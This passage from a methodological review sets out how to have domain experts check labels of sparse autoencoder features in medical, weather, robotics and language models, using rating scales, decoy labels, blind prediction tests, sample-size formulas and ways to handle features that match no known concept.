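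The model picked 286 features and matched the psychologists on 103 of them, compared with about 55 expected by chance. Using it as a first filter would reduce the psychologists' reading by 60% but lose a quarter of the good features. That trade is reasonable for someone who needs a few features that work, but poor for someone who wants to claim that a model has no feature for a given trait.

Vague traits are unlikely to explain the model's errors, since the psychologists mostly agreed with one another before any discussion. Their kappa averaged 0.74, ranging from 0.63 for conscientiousness to 0.87 for agreeableness. The model also accepted twice as many features as the psychologists did, even though it was instructed to reject a feature if unsure.

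The study could report recall as well as precision only because the psychologists judged every candidate, including those the model rejected. If they had reviewed only the 286 features it accepted, they would not have found the 35 it wrongly rejected. A team that can't review everything should at least have experts read a random sample of the rejected candidates.

### The evidence determines the verdict

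The psychologists judged whether changing a feature moved the model's answers along a trait, but they did not judge any written labels. Their judgments correspond to dependence, one of the four claims a label can express. Someone who saw different evidence about the same feature could reasonably have reached the opposite verdict.

One candidate feature for conscientiousness fired on 88% of the sentences about conscientious behavior and 10% of those about the opposite. Anyone who saw only those sentences would probably accept the label. But strengthening or weakening the feature hardly changed the model's answers, so it should fail the psychologists' standard.

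The reverse can also happen. The feature the researchers chose to represent conscientiousness responds mainly to periods. In more than 99% of the conscientious sentences on which it fired, a period was among the three tokens that activated it most. An expert who saw only the highlighted tokens might call it "end of sentence". Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model gathers information about a trait at the ends of sentences, which would explain why a feature that fires on punctuation can affect behavior.

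A yes-or-no verdict also leaves out the size of an effect. The feature chosen for extraversion raised the share of extraverted answers on a personality questionnaire from 45% to 66%, while the one for openness raised the share of open answers only from 52% to 54%. Calling both features effective would mislead anyone who planned to use them.

Relevance to a task is an even looser standard. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, use SAE features to find gaps in training data. A language model such as GPT-4o mini selects the features relevant to a task, such as detecting toxic text, and one research question is whether people find the explanations reasonable. That standard suits their purpose, since a roughly accurate description may be enough to generate useful new examples. But suppose a feature labeled "insults about religion" fires on insults of every kind. Someone asked whether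 it is relevant to toxicity should say yes, even though the label is wrong, so high approval in such a test can't be compared with a clinician's rating of a diagnosis.

### Class selectivity and visual coherence

*Histoscope* presents a tool of the same name for inspecting SAE features in pathology models, and a blinded study in which two pathologists judged whether features were monosemantic. The SAE's input came from running UNI, a model trained on tissue images, on patches of colorectal tissue. The tool had classified features by how selective they were for one diagnostic class.

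The pathologists agreed that all 50 features the tool called monosemantic were monosemantic. They also judged 32 of the 38 features it called polysemantic to be monosemantic, so the tool was right about only 16% of those 38. According to *Histoscope*, this was mostly because the mislabeled features captured a form of tissue that occurs in several diagnostic classes.

The tool measures selectivity by the area under the precision-recall curve. For each class, it ranks the patches by how strongly they activate the feature, then measures how much of the top of the ranking belongs to that class. A feature scores high if nearly all of its strongest patches come from one class.

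Suppose a feature fires on 100 patches, all crowded with lymphocytes (a type of immune cell). Of these, 40 show tumor, 35 inflamed tissue and 25 healthy tissue. The best class, tumor, has a precision of only 40%, so the tool would label the feature polysemantic. A pathologist would see lymphocytes in every patch and call the feature monosemantic. *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model* reports individual features of this kind, whose activity closely follows the number of lymphocytes or plasma cells (also immune cells).

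The opposite mismatch is also possible. A feature could fire both on tumor that forms glands and on tumor cells floating in pools of mucus. If both belonged to the same diagnostic class, the feature would be perfectly selective for that class even though the two look very different. The pathologists found no such case among the 50, but they might have counted two forms of the same cancer as one meaning.

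Class selectivity was still informative. The pathologists judged six of the 88 features polysemantic, and all six were among the 38 that the tool had called polysemantic. If the tool's classification had been unrelated to the pathologists' judgments, the chance of this would have been about 0.5%. A team could therefore use selectivity to decide which features to review first, but not to discard features without review.

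A score of 50 out of 50 also leaves room for error. If the pathologists would reject 6% of all the features that the tool calls monosemantic, the chance that a random sample of 50 would include none of those is 0.94^50, or about 4.5%. The result therefore rules out error rates above roughly 6% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. This limit assumes that the 50 features were a random sample. If they came from the top of the tool's ranking, the limit applies only to features that are equally selective.

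The two groups together make up only about 0.2% of the SAE's 49,152 features, a count given on its download page, *Histoscope UNI/SPIDER TopK SAE*.

The abstract of *Histoscope* also reports that the pathologists judged 82% of feature panels monosemantic overall, but it doesn't give the number of panels. The two groups together would give 82 out of 88, or 93%, so the overall figure must be based on a different count. A total of 100 panels would fit if the pathologists had judged none of the other 12 monosemantic. The results for the two groups are safer to rely on because their denominators are clear.

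Finally, two pathologists could agree that a feature has one meaning but disagree about what to call it, such as whether the pattern they both see is cribriform. They could also be too willing to see a pattern, as the annotators in the study of BERT were when they found themes in most sets from random directions. Mixing in panels built from random directions would show how often they do this.

### Questions and scales

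A team should decide which claim to test before deciding what to show the experts. "Is this label right?" combines several questions, and experts who answer different ones will seem to disagree.

| What the team wants to know | What to show | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the feature has a single meaning | Cases from every band of activation, without the label | Do these cases share one thing, and what is it? |
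| Whether the name fits | The same cases with the label | Is the label correct, too broad, too narrow or wrong? |
| Whether the data support a named cause | The label and a list of the model's data fields | Could these data establish that cause? |
| Whether the boundary is right | Near misses on which the feature fires, and others on which it doesn't | Does the feature draw the line where you would? |
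| Whether the effect matches | Outputs with the feature strengthened and weakened | Does the change fit the label, and how large is it? |

Experts should answer the question about single meaning before they see the label, to limit anchoring.

When experts rate labels on a single five-point scale, the average score can hide serious errors. If 80% of labels score 5 and 20% score 1, the average is 4.2. It is also 4.2 if 80% score 4 and 20% score 5, although no label in that set has more than minor faults. The share of labels that at least one expert considers misleading is usually more useful than the average.

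The points on the scale can also overlap. In the intensive care study, 2 meant "misleading" and 3 meant "imprecise", but a label that calls general shock "cardiogenic" is both. Two clinicians with the same objection could therefore give different scores. Asking about accuracy and breadth separately would show that they agree.

Experts need an option such as "can't tell", because some records don't contain enough information to judge. They also need a rule for when to use it, because otherwise they may use it at very different rates, like the clinician who declared 45 ties and the one who declared none. For example, the instructions could reserve it for cases where the expert can name a missing measurement that would settle the question. Experts who reject a label should also write a better one. If three of them replace "cardiogenic shock" with "shock", the team learns that the label was too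 specific and has a replacement for it.

### Choosing the labels and the raters

The simplest defensible sample is a random draw from all the labels the team plans to use. If the team picks only the labels with the best automatic scores, or the ones that look most interesting, it learns only how good those labels are. The report should also state how many features never received a label. The thirty labels in the intensive care study represent 479 of the 1,280 features in its dictionary, so the study's results don't cover the rarer features.

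A purely random sample may contain few of the labels that could do the most harm, such as those that name a cause or imply a treatment. Sampling these more heavily solves the problem as long as the team corrects for it afterwards. Suppose 100 of 479 labels name a cause and the other 379 only describe measurements. Clinicians rate 50 of each kind and find 15 wrong in the first group and 2 wrong in the second. Pooling the two samples gives an error rate of 17%, but that overstates the rate for the whole set:

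overall error rate = (100 × 0.30 + 379 × 0.04) / 479 ≈ 9%

The report should give both the 9% figure and the 30% figure for labels that name a cause, because the 30% figure is the one that matters to someone reading a diagnosis on a screen.

The raters should be people who use the concept in their work, preferably from several institutions. A general intensive care doctor can judge "rising lactate", but a label that distinguishes types of heart failure may need a cardiologist. Relying on one rater is risky because people differ in strictness. In the intensive care study, clinician 1 rated 17% of the labels misleading, while clinician 4 rated none misleading. It helps if the experts first rate a few labels outside the sample and discuss how they used the scale. They should then rate the sample independently.

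Several ratings of the same label carry less information about the overall error rate than the same number of ratings spread over different labels. If N is the total number of ratings, k is the number per label and ρ is the correlation between two experts' ratings of the same label, then:

effective number of ratings = N / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

If each of thirty labels gets four ratings, and ratings of the same label have a correlation of 0.3 (near the middle of the kappa values in the intensive care study), the 120 ratings provide only about as much information as 63 independent ones. However, a team that collects one rating per label can't measure agreement and may miss a valid objection. A good compromise is to have every expert rate a shared set of about thirty labels, then divide the rest among them. Any label that names a cause should still have a second reader.

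### Adding decoy labels

An approval rate means little unless the team knows how often the same experts would approve a wrong label. To measure this, the team replaces some of the real labels with wrong ones, called decoys, and tells the experts that the set contains errors, but not which labels are wrong or how many.

A decoy, or deliberately wrong label, is easy to reject if it is taken at random from another feature. An expert who accepts "broken wrist" for a feature that fires on low blood pressure isn't reading the evidence. Decoys that are nearly right are a more useful test. For a feature that fires on shock of every kind, the decoys could be "septic shock" and "cardiogenic shock". For one that fires on high blood acidity, a decoy could add an unsupported cause such as kidney failure. Someone other than the raters has to confirm that each decoy is wrong, and no rater should see two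 labels for the same feature, because comparing them would make the error obvious.

Decoys also allow a rough correction for lenient or strict raters. Let A be the share of automatic labels that the experts accept, d the share of decoys they accept, and s the share they accept of labels known to be good, such as those that another group of experts wrote and agreed on. The share of automatic labels that are actually right is then about:

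p = (A − d) / (s − d)

Suppose the experts accept 80% of the automatic labels, 95% of the labels known to be good and 40% of the near-miss decoys. The estimated share of automatic labels that are right is then (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or about 73%. With only easy decoys, of which the experts accept 5%, the estimate would be (0.80 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or about 83%. The formula relies on the experts accepting the labeler's mistakes as often as they accept the decoys. Language models tend to make plausible mistakes, so the 73% estimate is probably closer to the truth.

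Decoys also make agreement easier to interpret, but the team should calculate kappa separately for the real labels. Experts will agree that an absurd decoy is wrong, so including many such decoys would raise kappa without showing that experts agree about the real labels.

### How many labels to rate

The number of labels depends on what the team wants to claim. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p when the experts find no errors, the team needs:

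n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To estimate an error rate p to within a margin m, it needs about:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

| Claim | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| No errors found, so the rate is below 10% | 29 |
| No errors found, so the rate is below 5% | 59 |
| No errors found, so the rate is below 1% | 299 |
| The rate is about 20%, give or take 10 points | 62 |
| The rate is about 20%, give or take 5 points | 246 |

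These numbers apply to a simple random sample from a large dictionary, with one verdict per label. A smaller dictionary needs a smaller sample. For a set of 479 labels, checking 163 is enough for the last row, instead of 246.

The number of decoys needed depends on how well the experts can tell them apart from real labels. If the experts accept 80% of real labels and 40% of decoys, the team needs about 20 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they accept 60% of decoys instead, the team needs about 80 of each.

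Suppose a team chooses 163 real labels and 80 decoys, and each judgment takes three minutes. Three clinicians who rate all 243 items would need about 12 hours each. If all three rate the same 30 items and divide the rest, each would need about five hours.

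## Testing labels on experts who do not see the answer

An expert who rates a label sees it together with the evidence, so the label can influence how she reads the evidence. Suppose a feature labeled "cardiogenic shock" fires on any patient who receives norepinephrine. A cardiologist who sees that label next to the records of ten patients with low blood pressure who are receiving norepinephrine may well accept it. But if she sees only the label and the record of a patient in septic shock, she will predict that the feature doesn't fire. If that patient is receiving norepinephrine, the feature does fire, and her mistaken prediction shows that the label is wrong.

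In a blind task, the expert gives an answer that the researchers already know. This shows whether a label conveys enough of the feature's meaning for someone to use it, while a rating shows only whether the label sounds right. Researchers have asked experts to predict from a label when a feature will fire, and to name a concept from examples. They have also compared automatic explanations with descriptions that a pathologist approved separately.

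### Predicting when a feature fires

In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained an SAE on the output of a model that helps search engines match medical questions to passages. The SAE has 3,072 features, of which at most 64 are active on any text. They used Google's MedGemma to label each feature from ten texts that activated it strongly and two that didn't activate it.

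Five medical experts then read labels and passages, and judged on a four-point scale whether the feature would fire. The test used 30 features and 30 passages, half of them positive (the feature fired) and half negative. The experts' averaged answers were right for 27 of the 30 passages, with an AUROC of 0.92. In all three errors, the feature fired but the experts hadn't expected it to.

The 95% confidence interval for 27 out of 30 runs from about 74% to 97%. The separate rates for firings and non-firings are less certain because each comes from only 15 passages. The experts recognized 12 of the 15 firings, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 55% to 93%. They made no false alarms on the 15 non-firings, but their underlying false-alarm rate could be as high as 18%.

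A single expert would probably do worse than the combined judgment of five. If each expert were right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote of five would be right about 90% of the time. A doctor usually reads a label alone, so a team should also report each expert's accuracy.

Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 features at random from the 60 with the best automatic scores, out of 2,379 scored, so the 90% applies only to the top 2.5% of labels. The automatic scorer's average AUROC of 0.74 covers all the scored features, so comparing it with the 90% doesn't show that the experts were better at the task.

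Some of the 60 features may also have reached the top by luck. The automatic score for each feature used at most three positive and three negative texts. A scorer that ranked six texts at random would put all three positive ones first 5% of the time, or for about 119 of 2,379 features. Most of the labels were better than useless, so luck can't explain all the high scores. But a team that selects features by score should give the experts new passages, because the same luck may affect the experts' results if the passages are reused.

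The feature also fired on half of the test passages, whereas an average feature in this SAE fires on about 2% of texts. Experts with a false-alarm rate of 5% would have a 46% chance of making no false alarms on 15 passages where the feature did not fire. If they also recognized 80% of firings, only about 25% of their predictions that the feature would fire on an ordinary text would be correct.

The negative passages were probably easy too, because any text that didn't activate the feature could be used as one. For the SAE's "kidney stones" feature, a passage about kidney failure would be a harder test than one about dental surgery.

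A passage counted as positive only if the feature was among the 20 most active on it, which excluded weaker firings. The automatic scorer's results suggest that weaker firings are much harder to predict. On average, the scorer gave a probability of 0.46 that a feature was firing when it was among the five most active, 0.13 when it ranked 46th to 64th, and 0.06 when it was inactive.

The equal numbers of features and passages suggest that the experts saw one passage per label. The test can therefore show how well the labels work as a group, but not which ones are good. Even a label as vague as "medicine" would pass if its only passage was positive.

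### Naming a concept from its examples

Showing experts a feature's firing but not its label can reveal meanings that nobody thought to ask about. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* with SMILY, a Google tool that finds images similar to a pathologist's own. Users could move a slider to get images with more of a concept, such as fused glands. Each slider added a concept activation vector (CAV) to the numbers that represented the image.

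The researchers tested four concepts: fused glands, tubular glands, the amount of stroma, and overstaining with a pink dye. Two pathologists rated how much of the named concept appeared in the search results, without knowing which results came from using the slider. The slider increased the average rating from 2.6 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, and its results had more of the concept in 99% of comparisons.

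A third pathologist then saw the images without the concept names and wrote down what the images had in common. This pathologist identified most of the concepts without adding others. For fused glands, however, the pathologist also listed three confounding concepts and considered two of them biologically correlated with fused glands.

The ratings covered only the intended concept, so they could not have revealed the extra ones. An image can show many fused glands and still share something else with the other images. But the study had only one pathologist and four concepts, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

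Twelve pathologists later used SMILY on difficult prostate cases. When the slider for fused glands was at its highest setting, SMILY sometimes returned benign stroma, whose small dots look like extremely fused glands. Cai and colleagues report that this was jarring because fused glands and benign stroma conflict biologically. They suggest including such look-alikes as negative examples when training the vector.

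### When a correlated concept is an error

The pathologist in the naming test found the biologically correlated concepts less surprising than the unrelated one. Whether the correlated concepts are errors depends on how someone uses the label. If a pathologist is searching for similar cases, it matters little that images of fused glands also show a pattern that usually accompanies them. But someone who uses the same feature to measure how much of a tumor has fused glands could get a badly wrong answer.

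The error matters most when the correlation doesn't hold. Suppose a feature labeled "cardiogenic shock" tracks the drugs used to treat it. The label will seem right for nearly every treated patient, but the feature won't activate for a patient whose shock nobody has recognized yet.

Some correlated findings are part of the concept practitioners use. Raised lactate is a cue for cardiogenic shock, so an expert who names it hasn't necessarily found a second meaning. If the team wrote a definition beforehand, it should determine which findings belong to the concept.

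For the rest, the team can look for cases that show one concept without the other. Suppose an expert names both "fused glands" and "poorly formed glands" for a feature labeled "fused glands". If the feature fires on 80% of images with only fused glands and 10% of images with only poorly formed glands, the label is reasonable. If the percentages are reversed, the label names the wrong concept. If both are 80%, the label should mention both types. If the available data has no images showing one type without the other, the team can't tell which one the feature responds to and should note this next to the label.

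### Comparing explanations with a written reference

If experts write or approve descriptions in advance, a team can test many explanations without asking an expert about each one. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that works this way, MorphoRecoveryBench. Its seven tasks cover cancers of six organs and include telling two types of lung cancer apart. The researchers collected the known visual signs of 11 classes of tumor from the medical literature. A pathologist then removed generic or ambiguous signs and approved a description of one to three sentences for each class.

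The benchmark tests explanations of whole classifiers, not labels of single features. The researchers' own method, SCOPE, starts with 989 pathology terms from the captions of teaching videos. It uses a combination of about 25 terms to approximate the numbers that represent a slide, then calculates how much each contributes to the classifier's output. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 turns the average contributions for a class into a short description, without being told which class it is. GPT-5.2 also judges how well the description matches the reference.

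| Source of the terms | F1 against the reference |
|---|---|
| Random terms | 0.09 |
| Similarity between the image and every term | 0.11 |
| SCOPE | 0.50 |

On average, SCOPE recovered 60% of the signs in the references, and 45% of its statements matched one. The classifier that used similarity to every term predicted accurately, with an average AUROC of 0.88, but its explanations were no better than random.

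GPT-5.2 was probably a lenient judge of SCOPE. 11 of SCOPE's explanations got an average F1 of 0.44 when a pathologist graded them, compared with 0.52 when GPT-5.2 did. The two mostly agreed on which explanations were better, with a correlation of 0.87 across 47 explanations from several methods. GPT-5.2 had instructions to accept any well-known clinical correlate as a match, so the benchmark counts many correlated concepts as correct.

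A label can differ from the reference and still be right. The references describe typical signs in broad terms, while SCOPE's explanations tend to be more specific. The slides may not show every sign in the literature, and the list of terms may lack the right word. When Lazard and colleagues added the missing terms for one type of liver cancer, its F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.72. But some mismatches were real errors, most often concepts that a pathologist wouldn't expect in that organ.

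The most serious limitation is that the references describe diseases, not what a classifier has learned. If a classifier relied on a mark left by one hospital's scanner, an accurate explanation would score zero, while a textbook description of the cancer would score perfectly. Withholding the class name from GPT-5.2 reduces this risk, but it could still identify a cancer from a few terms and fill in the rest from its training data. Testing with random terms wouldn't reveal this because they aren't associated with any particular cancer.

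A separate score measures how well the ten highest-ranked terms fit the reference before GPT-5.2 writes anything. SCOPE scored 0.62 and random terms 0.07, so the match doesn't come only from the writing. It would also be useful to have other pathologists describe the same slides and to score their descriptions in the same way, since even an expert might score well below 1.

### Choosing a task

The costs in this table are rough estimates.

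| Task | Expert time | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict firing from the label | About a minute per case | Labels that are too vague, too broad or too narrow, if the cases include near misses and weak firings | A wrong name that happens to predict firing in the available data |
| Name the concept from examples | Several minutes per feature, plus time to compare the answers with the labels | Extra meanings that nobody asked about | Cases of the concept on which the feature doesn't fire |
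| Compare with a written reference | Hours per class at first, then little for each new explanation | Known signs that an explanation omits, and statements without support in the reference | Whether the model uses those signs, or whether an unexpected statement is a discovery |

Naming is most useful when a team suspects that a feature has several meanings. A written reference suits a team that wants to compare many explanation methods on well-understood diseases. Prediction is usually the best way to check a large set of feature labels, because each answer is quick and the correct answer is already known.

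### Combining predictions with ratings

Prediction is also easy to combine with ratings, as long as the predictions come first:

1. Draw 30 labels at random from all the labels the team plans to use.
2. For each label, choose six cases that the labeler hasn't seen: two strong firings, one weak firing, two near misses on which the feature is inactive, and one random inactive case.
3. Have three experts independently predict, from the label and the case alone, whether the feature fires.
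4. Show the experts which cases made the feature fire, then have them rate the label and replace it if they reject it.
5. Report accuracy separately for each type of case and each expert, along with the ratings.

At one minute per prediction and three minutes per rating, this would take each expert about four and a half hours. Six cases are too few to judge a single label with confidence, since someone guessing would get at least five right 11% of the time, but they are enough to pick out labels that need more cases.

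Labels are most informative when the experts' predictions and ratings disagree. If experts like a label but predict badly from it, the label probably sounds plausible but describes the feature poorly. If they predict well but reject the label, it may match when the feature fires but name the wrong concept, as "cardiogenic shock" can in a cardiac unit. The team should then test the experts' replacement label on patients for whom the two labels give different predictions about whether the feature fires.

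## Deciding what to do with features that match no working concept

After experts have checked the labels, some features will still match nothing that practitioners have a name for, and the right response depends on the reason. A feature may fire on unrelated inputs that the SAE failed to separate (residue), or cover only part of a concept that practitioners do name. It may respond to an artifact, such as the make of a scanner or a hospital's style of notes. It may also track a real pattern that nobody has needed to name.

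| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact | Change the form of a case but not its content, or compare similar cases from different sources | The firing follows the scanner, the template or the model's own layout |
| Fragment of a concept | Combine the feature with others that fire on the same concept | Nearly all its firings fit the concept, and the group matches it much better than any single feature |
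| Unnamed regularity | Show experts examples, then have them predict the firing on new cases from another site | They learn to predict it |
| Residue | The same prediction test | They can't learn to predict it, or they find several unrelated groups of cases |

The artifact test should come first, because a radiologist can learn to recognize a scanner's images as easily as a disease. Suppose a feature fires on 20% of scans from scanner A and 5% of scans from scanner B. If scanner A is in the emergency department, its patients may be sicker, which could explain the difference. If the rates stay the same among patients with the same diagnosis and severity, the scanner is more likely to be the cause.

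Failing the prediction test doesn't prove that a feature is residue, since the pattern may be real but too subtle for people to see.

### Weather features that forecasters would recognize

Outside medicine, one of the most detailed examples comes from GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the weather six hours ahead from the current weather and the weather six hours earlier. It represents the globe as a mesh of 40,962 points, with 512 numbers at each point. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained an SAE with 4,096 features on the numbers from the middle layer, allowing 32 features to be active at each point.

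Researchers used storm outlines from a crowdsourced dataset to find a feature for tropical cyclones. For each feature, a simple classifier used only that feature's activation to predict whether a point was inside an outline. The best feature had an F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron.

An F1 score of 0.48 is better than it looks, because only about one point in 10,000 was inside a cyclone. That is about four points on the whole mesh at any moment, on average. If a cyclone's outline contains four points and a feature fires on two of them and on two points outside, its F1 is 0.5. A feature that matches half the storms perfectly and fires in the wrong place for the rest also scores 0.5. The feature closely followed the individual storms that MacMillan and Ouellette examined, so misplaced edges probably explain much of the error. They also counted points that were only partly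 inside an outline as outside.

For atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, a single neuron reached an F1 of 0.30, and all but one of the SAEs did better. The researchers found no feature for blocking, in which a high-pressure system stays in place and holds up the weather around it. The best F1 there was 0.1.

MacMillan and Ouellette tested whether the forecast depends on the cyclone feature by strengthening or weakening the feature by up to 50% at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. A stronger feature produced a stronger predicted storm. The largest increase produced a physically impossible runaway storm, but under the other changes the storm roughly kept Ida's path and weakened over land. For moderate changes, wind and pressure around the eye also stayed in the balance that physics requires.

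This is good evidence that the forecast depends on the feature, but it doesn't establish which storms the feature covers. A feature for rotating storms in general could have the same effect on a hurricane forecast. Winter storms would be useful near misses to test because they also rotate but draw their energy from temperature contrasts.

### What stayed unnamed in GraphCast

The study names roughly a dozen of the 4,096 features. Most of the others are unnamed because nobody has examined them, not because they failed a test.

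Some unmatched features are clearly artifacts. GraphCast's mesh is made by repeatedly dividing the faces of a 20-sided solid, and the points from the early divisions have longer connections than the rest. Several features fire in a pattern that follows this mesh instead of the weather. MacMillan and Ouellette also trained an SAE on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. That SAE's features still had daily and seasonal cycles, so a cycle alone isn't evidence that GraphCast learned anything.

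Two features seem to track the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which GraphCast doesn't receive as an input. The researchers point out that this is only a correlation. Any feature that follows the northern winter will roughly follow Arctic ice, so a better test would use years with unusually little ice for the season.

The missing blocking feature is harder to explain. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) argues that ordinary SAEs can merge several physical mechanisms into one feature because weather is nonlinear. For example, higher pressure doesn't simply mean more blocking. GraphCast's input may also be part of the reason, since it covers only two moments six hours apart and forecasters usually require blocking to last for days. A classifier trained on all 512 numbers would show whether the model has information about blocking at all.

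Even the cyclone feature may be a fragment. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five SAEs on the same layer of GraphCast with different random starting points and compared their features with records of 205 cyclones. Across the five SAEs, the best feature's median F1 for a cyclone's position ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, and its lead over the runner-up ranged from 0.027 to 0.308. In one SAE, the feature that best matched the position was not the one that best matched the pressure pattern.

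They also measured how widely the match with each property was spread across the dictionary. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total matching score, then:

effective number of features = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

This measure equals 4 when four features have equal shares of the score, and 1 when a single feature has the whole score. In the most closely studied SAE, it was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for the pressure pattern and 703 for intensity. The high figure for intensity partly reflects many weak matches, but it still suggests that no single feature should be labelled "cyclone intensity".

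A feature can also seem misplaced because it refers to a different time. In GraphCast's deeper layers, the leading feature matched the cyclone's position six hours later more closely than its current position. A forecaster who compared the feature with the current map would see a badly drawn boundary, but "cyclone position in six hours" might be a good label for it.

Performance also varied over a storm's life. For Hurricane Dorian in 2019, F1 reached 0.85 near the storm's peak, but the feature was weak while Dorian was forming and fading. It would therefore be of little use for early warning.

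### Labels for a robot's failures

Robotics provides an example of a plausible label that fails. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) studies OpenVLA, which controls a robot arm using camera images and written instructions. The researchers recorded 500 simulated attempts at ten household tasks, about half of which succeeded, and trained an SAE with 2,048 features. They looked for features where the 30 attempts with the strongest activation nearly all failed or nearly all succeeded. An AI model that can interpret images described what the robot was doing when each feature's activation rose.

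Across 12 descriptions, the average AUROC for predicting a feature's activity on new clips was 0.76, compared with 0.58 when the researchers shuffled the descriptions. The average hides large differences:

| Feature | Failures among its 30 strongest attempts | AUROC of its description | AUROC of shuffled descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 467 | 29 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 850 | 29 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| 1578 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

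Feature 850 is strongly associated with failure, and its description, "open gripper approaching the not-yet-grasped middle moka pot", is specific and easy to picture. But the description predicted the feature's activity worse than guessing would. The description of feature 1578 scored well, but so did descriptions of other features. With only 261 clips for all 12 descriptions, each score is a rough estimate.

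A feature's association with failure can also mislead. OpenVLA failed 88% of its attempts to put two moka pots on a stove, so a feature that only responded to that scene would look like a failure feature. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task would reveal the error.

No forecasters or robot operators judged the labels in these studies. The results show that some features track storms or stalled robot arms, but they don't show whether the people who do the work would define these events the same way. There is even less evidence from operators than from clinicians.

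### Discovery or false discovery

Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, and by "unknown" they mean that the researcher couldn't have specified the answer in advance. For example, a researcher might search an SAE's features for ones that predict how many people engage with a news headline, and the answer may be as familiar as surprise. Their claim is fairly modest, because once the researcher has identified surprise this way, people can rate new headlines for it and the researcher no longer needs the feature.

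*Glyph* is more ambitious, because it looks for markers of disease that doctors may not know. The researchers extracted 4,285 features from models of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results. They tested each feature against 141 diseases diagnosed one to four years after the scan, for a total of 604,185 pairs. At the usual 5% significance level, about 30,000 pairs would pass by chance, so they used a stricter threshold that should limit the chance of even one false positive to about 5%. At this threshold, 4,463 associations involving 397 features passed, and 74% of those associations replicated at a second hospital.

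The features also improved predictions. For 21 diseases, adding ten features per disease to markers from published research raised the average AUROC on new patients from 0.749 to 0.774.

Feature I76 shows what a team can lose by discarding every feature that automatic labeling can't name. The labeler, working from radiology reports, found no description that predicted when I76 fires. But radiologists looking at the images saw severely distended, fluid-filled loops of bowel, and the feature was associated with later infections, including sepsis. Radiologists could already describe this finding, and I76 seemed to match no concept only because the reports often omitted the finding.

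Another feature, I87, was associated with 96 of the 141 diseases and remains unnamed. Covering parts of 15 scans showed that it responds mainly to the liver, the spleen, nearby veins and the first part of the small intestine. It often fires on patients who have had their gallbladder removed, but that didn't explain its associations with disease. The researchers call it an "uncharacterized hepatobiliary pattern" (hepatobiliary refers to the liver and bile ducts) and suggest that it may be a sign nobody has recognized before. However, a feature linked to so many diseases could also reflect how ill or how heavily treated a patient is.

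The first objection to such discoveries is that they may be lucky matches, which are as much of a problem here as in a search for known concepts. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) argues that manual inspection and automatic scores can't rule out lucky matches, and recommends controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted findings that are false.

Suppose a team has 2,000 unmatched features, of which 20 track a real regularity. A test passes 80% of those 20 and 5% of the rest, so 16 real features and 99 others pass. Only 14% of the 115 that pass are real, but a language model could write a convincing name for every one. If the team repeats the test on independent data, about 13 real features and 5 others pass both times, which raises the share of real features to 72%.

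Repeating a result across hospitals doesn't remove confounding, because the same confounder may be present at all of them. *Glyph* reports that only 1,198 of the 4,463 associations (27%) remained after adjusting for factors such as age and smoking, and for other features linked to the same disease. The feature for ascites, a buildup of fluid in the abdomen, lost 54 of its 68 associations. I87 kept 52 of its 96, but the adjustment was sensitive to a cutoff the researchers chose by inspection. They also treated repeat scans of the same patient as independent, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

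None of these statistics test whether a feature's name is correct. Researchers can check whether I87 predicts heart attacks at a new hospital without knowing what it represents, but they need separate evidence to call it a liver pattern. In the robot study, feature 850 was strongly associated with failure even though its description was wrong. An unmatched feature is therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses, as long as the team reports it by number until a proposed name passes a test.

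### Teaching a pattern without a name

Experts can sometimes learn a machine's concept from examples alone. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. Without using an SAE, they searched for directions in AlphaZero's activity that could account for the plans it chose. They kept only those that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and that helped another AI system choose moves.

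The researchers turned these concepts into chess puzzles for four top grandmasters. In one position, most players would continue an attack by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. The grandmasters tried to find AlphaZero's moves before and after studying examples of its choices, and all four improved.

Four players are too few to show how well this would work for others. Comparing the players with their own earlier results can't separate learning a particular concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would help to distinguish the two. Chess also has an advantage over medicine because strong programs can check whether an unfamiliar move is good.

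A similar experiment could test I87. One group of radiologists would study scans on which I87 fires strongly, and another would study scans chosen using a random direction in the model's activity. Both groups would then predict whether I87 fires on new scans. The second group is needed for comparison because people readily find themes in meaningless sets, as the annotators in the BERT study did. If only the group that studied I87 improved, the pattern would be visible to people, and those radiologists would be good candidates to name it.

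### Five possible decisions

The team can then choose one of five actions for each label.

| Decision | When to choose it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Experts can predict the firing from the label, near misses included, about as well as they agree with each other | Use the name for the kinds of data tested |
| Narrow | The label claims more than the evidence supports, such as a cause or a subtype that the feature misses | Reduce the claim, then test the new label on new cases |
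| Merge | Several features match a concept well only as a group | Name the group and not its individual members |
| Reject | The firings are unrelated or follow an artifact | Remove the name and record any artifact |
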